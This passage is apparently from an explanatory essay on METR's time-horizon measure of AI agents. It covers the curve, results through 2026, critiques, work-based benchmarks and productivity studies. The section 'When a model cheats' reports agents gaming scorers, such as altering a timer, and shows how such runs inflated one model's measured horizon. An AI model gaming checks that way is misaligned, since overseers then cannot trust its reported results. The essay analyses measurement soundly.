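METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (ln h − ln t)))

- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- P(t) is the model's predicted chance of completing it.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- ln is the natural logarithm. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 1 minute to 2 counts as the same step as going from 8 hours to 16.

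The formula simplifies to P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b). The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the chance is 80%, where (t ÷ h)^b equals 0.25. Together, the two horizons determine b and therefore the whole curve.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passes on METR's original figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The chance of success on a task four times as long as the 50% horizon follows in three steps:

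1. The 80% horizon is 25 ÷ 137, or 0.182, of the 50% horizon.
2. Since 0.182^b must equal 0.25, b is ln 0.25 ÷ ln 0.182, or about 0.81.
3. For a task four times as long, (t ÷ h)^b is 4^0.81, or about 3.1, so the chance is 1 ÷ 4.1, or 24%.

By this curve, GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of the tasks that take a person a little over nine hours.

### Human time and machine time

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty. People often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent five times as fast would finish a two-hour task in 24 minutes. An agent that takes all weekend to do something a person could do in 20 minutes has succeeded only at a 20-minute task.

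A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the model on a task it has failed every time will probably produce another failure.

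The horizon also applies only to the kinds of tasks in the suite. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects a single model's horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, for example from minutes in one field to days in another.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% standard doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but not a 99% horizon. METR would need many more tasks to measure that accurately, most of them very short, and faulty tasks would distort the result. If a model did 50 short tasks perfectly but the scoring program wrongly failed it on one, its measured success rate would be 98%, below the 99% required.

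### The record from 2023 to 2026

METR released a second version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table uses this version for every model except GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
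| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |
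| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week, on a newer suite | Not reported |

The first five rows date from January, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

To calculate the intervals, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its task groups, tasks and runs, and fits a new curve to each sample. The results vary most for the strongest models, because the suite contains few long tasks that those models fail, so a wide range of curves fits the data. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein says of the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

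The choice of tasks matters too. In Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR calculated doubling times with both versions:

| Period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

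The figures for the whole period match partly because METR reused its old measurements of the earliest models. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

By February, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the strongest models had nearly saturated the larger suite. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November it published a replacement suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer and some that are more open-ended.

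Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't evidence of further acceleration. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the update, gives the original chart's doubling time as four months. The chart's actual figure was about seven months, so comparing the two press figures hides most of the change since March 2025.

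Multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

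This could explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was near the bottom of the flat stretch, but not growth above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, was already past the flat stretch. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. This pace agrees with the November figure, though two models with wide intervals are weak evidence of a trend.

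### When a model cheats

An agent can get a high score without doing the task. For instance, an agent told to make a program run faster might alter the timer. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

Those decisions can largely determine the result. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if runs in which it cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

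A change in scoring can have such a large effect because of the curve's shape. Suppose that, with cheating counted as failure, a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks and 45% of sixteen-hour tasks. A logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rates might rise to 75% and 65%. The curve is then much flatter and does not cross 50% until about 96 hours. The horizon is eight times as long, although the model has not completed any more tasks honestly. It is also six times as long as the longest task in the example, so it depends on the assumption that the curve continues in the same way beyond sixteen hours, where there are no tasks to check it.

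Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes overstates what it can do, but counting them as failures could understate it, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Failure is still the right score for someone who wants the work done, since altering a timer, for example, doesn't make a program faster.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler model of reliability in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many steps, and one serious mistake can ruin the whole task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a related explanation, that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single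 steps.

A constant failure rate gives the same formula as radioactive decay:

P(t) = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

If the chance of completing a task of length h is one half, the chance of completing one twice as long is one quarter. The 80% horizon is then 0.32 × h, about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × h. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes.

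The 80% horizons that METR obtains from its fitted curves are shorter than Ord's model predicts. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, though he argues that on real tasks inside Google and OpenAI the equivalent is only 9 and 16 minutes. The other two pairs come from tdo:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | 80% horizon on METR's curve | METR's 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
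|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At least 5 hours 9 minutes | About 4 hours | At most 0.25 |

Models therefore fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate implies. For a task four times as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, Ord's constant-rate formula gives a 6% chance of success, compared with 24% on METR's curve. GPT-5 would have a 99% chance of success on tasks of about two minutes by his formula, but only about half a minute by METR's curve. Both 99% figures are estimates that METR has too few suitable tasks to check.

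One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how easily they go wrong. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, as Ord proposes, but the agent's chance of success falls to 50% after 30 minutes on half the tasks and after 16 hours on the other half. Across the whole set, the 50% horizon is then 1 hour 51 minutes and the 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The risky tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, while the safe ones keep it up at long lengths.

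GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length, which fits this explanation. The measured ratios are therefore evidence against one failure rate for all tasks, but they don't show whether the rate is constant within a single task. An employer who needs high reliability will probably have to hand over shorter tasks than Ord's ratio suggests. Someone who can tolerate many failures and recognise a success has better odds on long tasks than his formula gives.

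### Witkin's objections

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. His first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and his colleagues had themselves listed five ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary work:

- A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements.
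- The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require it to economise on a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the result.
- The surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them.

They also rated the tasks on 16 factors that make work messy. No model they tested completed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, since those tasks are closest to real software work. It would have been a better guide to how useful the models were in an office in early 2025. But the tested models had horizons of about an hour at most, so the figure is weak evidence about models that can finish work lasting days.

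Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in METR's suite, and found public solutions for 11 groups and public tasks without solutions for another 10. Marcus, also a critic of the chart, says that most of the problems are unpublished. Both may be right, since Witkin counts groups and the groups contain different numbers of tasks. Memorised solutions would raise success rates unevenly, and Witkin argues that nobody could then tell how much of the success came from ability.

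He considers the human times a more serious weakness. The HCAST team recruited its 140 testers mainly through METR employees' professional network. METR's suite used 286 of their successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. The testers also earned $50 to $100 an hour, so working slowly earned them more. If people dawdled, the tasks would look longer than they are, and so would the horizons of the models that completed them.

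The pay encouraged slow work less than this suggests, because testers could also earn bonuses, which Witkin describes. Suppose a tester earns $80 an hour and a task takes four hours on average. The bonus for completing it is half the hourly rate for those four hours, or $160, and the bonus for being the fastest is the full rate, or $320. Someone with a chance of being the fastest would lose money by stretching the work out for another hour to earn $80. A tester who is well behind doesn't have this reason to hurry.

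*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR ignores failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon halves, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

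Witkin is therefore right that the horizons themselves are uncertain, but his complaint about testers casts much less doubt on the trend. *How to game the METR plot* raises the separate problem that companies train their models on the kinds of cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that METR uses. When the piece was written, the suite had only 14 tasks in the range that determined the leading models' horizons, so one or two more successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Growth from such training would reflect real skill at those tasks but would be a poor guide to how well models do other work.

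The November suite partly addresses the complaint about realism. It includes tasks that require judgement, on which models still do worse than people. It also includes longer tasks, so METR can again find work that the best models fail. But the work-week horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time measure performance on the whole suite or on its checkable tasks, so neither shows the horizon for judgement tasks alone.

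The update does little to improve the data on how long tasks take people. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most human times in the new suite are estimates. Cost is an obvious reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

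Experts' estimates of task length avoid the problem of slow or unusual testers, but they could distort the trend if the error grows with task length. Suppose experts estimate one-hour tasks correctly but think that 20-hour tasks take 40 hours. A rise in the horizon from one hour to 20 would then look like a rise to 40, or 5.3 doublings, which take 19 months at 3.6 months each. The real rise would be 4.3 doublings, with a doubling time of 4.4 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias in the older data, where METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. That would make long tasks look too short and progress look too slow.

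## How far test results carry over to real work

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a work week doesn't mean that it can do a week of ordinary work. As Understanding AI points out, benchmark tasks are mostly well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Researchers have tried to find out how much this matters by building tests from paid work and by studying people who use AI models in their jobs.

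### Tests built from paid work

In September 2025 Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GDPval. From the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, they chose 44 occupations by total wages, including only those done mostly at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had produced, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task comes with any files it requires and takes a person about seven hours on average.

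An expert in the same occupation scores a model by comparing its work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picking the better one or calling a tie. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, produced very different results. It comes from Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already completed, including product animations, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met this standard on six projects, or 2.5%.

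| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals' past work in 44 occupations | Completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Standard | An expert prefers the model's product or calls it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in early 2026 | 83.0% | About 4% |

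The early 2026 scores are older than GPT-6 Astra, so they are poor evidence about models from that autumn. The gap between the two tests still needs explaining, because the same generation of models took both.

Task length explains some of the gap. If success fell with length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, a model that succeeded on 47.6% of seven-hour tasks would succeed on about 22% of 29-hour tasks. That is still almost nine times the launch score on the Remote Labor Index.

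Much of the rest probably comes from the kind of work. Many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, and the agents of 2025 were much better at text and code. They also often couldn't inspect their own results properly, and one drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. A freelance project also tends to have several parts that must all be usable, whereas a legal memo with one weak paragraph might still beat a human expert's memo. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it delivers a complete project only 2.8% of the time.

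GDPval's instructions also explain more of the job. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and her colleagues shortened them so that it had to work out more of the context. Neither test lets the model talk to the client, which is how a freelancer would normally find out what the client wants. The 83% therefore measures how well a model carries out an assignment that an experienced professional has already specified. Even then, about one in six of the model's products was worse than the human's, and someone has to check the work to find them.

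### Tasks that need judgement

An employee often has to decide what is worth doing, and it may take months to find out whether she was right. METR added several *judgement tasks* of this kind, where nobody can check success automatically or quickly, to the suite that Kinniment and colleagues describe. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so part of that shortfall could reflect disagreement with the people who set the standard.

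METR describes the evaluation designs less harshly. It rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both accounts can be right if designs can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use, just as a new researcher's proposal can be competent but not worth running. The headline that no design was useful also leaves out the improvement over the year.

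A count of zero useful designs is stronger evidence when the model has made more attempts. A model that produced a useful design a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of producing none in ten attempts, but almost no chance of producing none in fifty.

METR had already found a similar split in the spring. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code, a task that would take a person weeks. They did significantly worse at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. METR based this partly on eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

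The usual explanation is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Such tasks are also easy for METR to score, so automatically scored benchmarks would consist largely of the work that models do best. Ryan Greenblatt similarly holds that agents do best at software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes an attempt to test such explanations by having GPT-5.4 rate METR's older tasks on various properties, then comparing those ratings with how difficult the tasks were for AI systems. No simple, measurable property described the agents' strengths well. This counts only a little against the usual explanation, because every task in the older suite had automatic scoring, so the study couldn't show what happens when nobody can check the result.

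Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan had argued that AGI is not a milestone, welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Each judgement takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

In programming, automatic test results can be compared directly with people's judgments of the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of past problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes the project's automatic tests. METR asked several maintainers, the people who decide what code goes into a project, to review solutions that AI agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR's note of March 2026, reports that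 the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written solutions that the projects had actually accepted, and METR adjusted for this in its figure of one half. The agents were still at a disadvantage because they got only one attempt. A human contributor would usually fix the code after reading the reviewer's comments, and an agent might have been able to do the same.

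A rejection rate this high could eliminate a model's 80% time horizon instead of only shortening it. If maintainers rejected half of all passing code, however short the task, a model that passed every automatic test would still get only half its work accepted, so it would not reach 80% at any task length. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because maintainers probably accept a larger share of short fixes than long ones.

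### Developers working with AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI saves programmers time, which it can do even when its code needs fixing. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

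The developers used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and their tasks took them about two hours on average. But they already knew their projects, so they could do more in an hour than the newcomers whose times METR uses to measure horizons, and they had less to gain from help.

The result was soon out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December 2025 to February 2026 says newer models speed developers up. In the follow-up study, METR estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time.

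METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. For example, suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving her 25% overall. If she holds back 40 of the 50 tasks that AI would speed up, only ten of the 60 tasks left in the study benefit from AI, and the measured saving falls to about 8%. Many developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer showed how much they got done. METR now considers the method unreliable.

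Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but hardly more reliable. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the effect is that large. Its first trial gives a good reason for doubt, because the developers in it were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

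### Inside OpenAI and Google

The most realistic evidence comes from the AI companies, which can see what their own researchers ask of their agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to examine researchers' sessions, judge whether the agent had done what it was asked, and estimate how long a person would have needed. The charts left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may have made the agents look more successful if those sessions contained more of the work that required judgement. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention.

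OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The averages combine widely different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 35% of requests to launch one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for broader categories from the same data: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest rate, 25%, was for writing the code that runs finished models. Models do very well on programming benchmarks, but that skill doesn't carry over here. Unlike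 a benchmark problem, which stays fixed, such code presumably has to fit into a large system that the company keeps changing.

The researchers' comments also fit METR's results on judgement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), some said that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with every central idea behind Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

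Agents can be very useful without finishing work alone. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer who used a model from 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a METR study of Anthropic, which concluded that the company was improving its models "on well-specified tasks" at around twice the earlier rate and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Staff told METR that this came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from fully autonomous work. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure well.

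### Naam's estimate of the gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam converts the company data into time horizons. He puts the agents' 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for researchers setting ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

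He compares these with the estimated 80% horizons of the same companies' models on METR's benchmark, and finds the benchmark figures 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. That implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours. Both are estimates rather than METR measurements, based on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was about four hours. Using that figure instead would reduce the gap to 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google, but this makes the gap look smaller by comparing an older model with newer ones.

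Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The growth rate matters more than the current size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's did, agents would reach today's benchmark level on real work in about a year and a half. If those horizons grow much more slowly, it could take many years.

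### What could explain it

One reply is that experts finish familiar tasks faster than METR's testers do. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. At that factor, 16 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time would equal 2 hours 40 minutes of a newcomer's, and the gaps would shrink to about 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. But the full factor applies only if OpenAI's classifier estimated how long the company's own experts would take. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would need, so the right factor could be well below ten.

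People also give agents vague or impossible tasks, which METR tries to remove from its suite. OpenAI's two October success rates allow a rough estimate of the effect. If they belong to tasks of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the midpoints of their ranges on METR's logarithmic scale, a logistic curve through them gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon for the possible ones would be about 26 minutes, and if 20% were impossible, about 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of two or three, but not a factor of 33. Naam's OpenAI figure already includes an allowance for them, so applying the full correction to it would count them twice.

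Vague tasks differ from impossible ones because handling them is part of most jobs. A good assistant given an unclear request asks what her boss meant, or knows him well enough to guess. It makes sense to remove vague tasks from the data to measure how well a model follows clear instructions, but its failures on them should count when judging whether it could replace the assistant.

Others reply to Naam that success is rising quickly. The same rough method, applied to March and October, shows that the answer depends on the standard of reliability:

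| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon on the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon on the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents inside OpenAI improved almost as fast as models did on METR's benchmark when measured at 50% success, but they hardly improved at 80%. They became much better at long tasks, but the fitted curve also became flatter, which implies that they still failed at many short ones. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore much stronger for an employer who needs reliable work than for one who can discard half the attempts.

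The 80% figures are unreliable, however, because both lie far below two hours, where these two success rates provide no direct evidence. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve's 80% horizon would have been about 36 minutes, so a worse result would have produced a longer horizon. OpenAI sorts tasks into more ranges than these two, and a good estimate has to use the shorter ones. The curve's match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure allows for bad tasks and the curve does not.

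The rise in success is uncertain too, because the researchers chose the tasks. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what they delegate. If monitoring, launching training runs and writing code for finished models made up 20%, 40% and 40% of their requests, and agents succeeded at the October rates for each, the average would be 40%. If researchers learned to hand over more of what agents do well, so that the shares became 50%, 25% and 25%, the average would rise to about 55% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI's September data showed researchers delegating longer and higher-level work as the year went on, so the agents may have improved more than their success rates suggest. A company could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving each new model the same sample of its researchers' old requests.

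## From completing tasks to automating a job

Even if OpenAI's agents completed every task its researchers gave them, the researchers would still have to decide which tasks to give. An employer may still need a worker after an AI system can do most of the tasks in the job, for several reasons.

### The parts that remain

Suppose AI does 80% of a worker's hours ten times faster and makes no difference to the other 20%. A project that used to take her 100 hours now takes 8 + 20, or 28. She works about 3.6 times as fast, although most of her work goes ten times as fast. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

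S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

- p is the share of the hours that AI speeds up.
- s is how many times faster that share goes.
- S is how many times faster the whole job goes.

| Share of the hours that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole job if that share goes ten times faster | Speed of the whole job if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
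| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The unchanged part of the job limits how much time AI can save, however good AI becomes at the rest. It also becomes most of the job. The worker in the example now spends 20 of her 28 hours, or 71%, on what used to be a fifth of her work.

People can lose their jobs to AI even if it can't do all of their work. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, and customers want no more of that work than before, an employer with ten workers needs only three. The occupation survives, but most of the people in it have to find other work.

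### Mistakes and the cost of finding them

Many tasks consist of steps that depend on one another. If any mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a twenty-step task correctly 36% of the time (0.95^20). To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

A person who checked every step and corrected nine out of ten mistakes would also raise the success rate to 90%, but she would have to work alongside the agent throughout. An agent that noticed its own mistakes could reach the same rate without her.

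Checking only the finished product takes less time, but delegating a task to an agent can still take longer than doing it oneself. Suppose a person needs t minutes to do a task and c minutes to check an agent's version, and has to do the task herself whenever the agent fails, which happens with probability f. Delegating then takes her c + f × t minutes on average, so she saves time only if c is less than (1 − f) × t. For a one-hour task that the agent fails 30% of the time, checking must take less than 42 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes, she saves 27 minutes on average, but if it takes 45, delegating takes 3 minutes longer than doing the task herself.

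Anthropic cut its productivity forecasts roughly in half after accounting for how often its model Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. In the company's first systematic study of Claude's success rate, which used two million conversations and transcripts from November 2025, Claude succeeded less often as the work became more complex.

### Context and responsibility

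Dwarkesh Patel complains that models don't learn on the job, a limitation that also takes up managers' time. If a manager delegates the same kind of task to an agent 200 times a year and has to explain it for 20 minutes each time, she spends about 67 hours a year on explanations. A new employee who needed the explanation 15 times would take up five hours. The agent could therefore do all 200 tasks better than the employee and still be more trouble to manage.

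Someone also has to be accountable for the result. An engineer who signs off on a bridge can lose her licence if it collapses, and her client relies on that. An AI system has no licence to lose, and making it more capable doesn't change that. A contract might solve the problem if the developer agreed to pay for the system's mistakes, and the developer would be more willing to agree if the system rarely made any.

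### Cheaper services and new work

When AI makes a service cheaper, people usually buy more of it. Suppose the 3.6-fold gain in speed lowers the price by the same factor. If customers then buy 3.6 times as much, the number of workers stays the same. If they buy only twice as much, employment falls by 44%, and if they buy five times as much, it rises by about 40%.

Cheaper services also create tasks that hardly anyone did before. A small firm that could never afford a lawyer might start using written contracts, and then need someone to negotiate them and deal with breaches. Whether this work goes to people depends on whether AI can do it too.

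### Radiology since 2016

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told people to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton narrowed his claim in 2025, saying he had meant only analyzing images. His forecast about that task has held up much better than his advice to stop training people for the job.

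AI now reads some kinds of scan as well as qualified radiologists, and occasionally better, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. By the start of 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist interviewed in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, says that AI reads chest and bone scans in emergency departments about as well as an ordinary radiologist but worse than a specialist in those scans.

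The number of radiologists rose anyway. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it had ten years ago, and still too few. The latest figures he and others give are:

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists in the US | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
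| Open positions | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days |
| Forecast number of radiologists | Up 26% or more over the next three decades |

Most of the reasons given above apply to radiologists. Besides reading scans, they advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Suppose a radiologist spends half her time reading scans and writing reports, and AI halves the time this takes. Work that used to take her 100 hours now takes 75. If the number of patients rises by a third, her hospital needs as many radiologists as before.

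Checking the machine's work is especially hard because the machine is usually right. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford, told El Espectador that even a system more reliable than an expert will make some mistakes that a human wouldn't. The radiologist has to find these rare mistakes among many correct readings. Doctors are more used to ignoring software than checking it, and they ignore about half the automatic warnings in electronic medical records.

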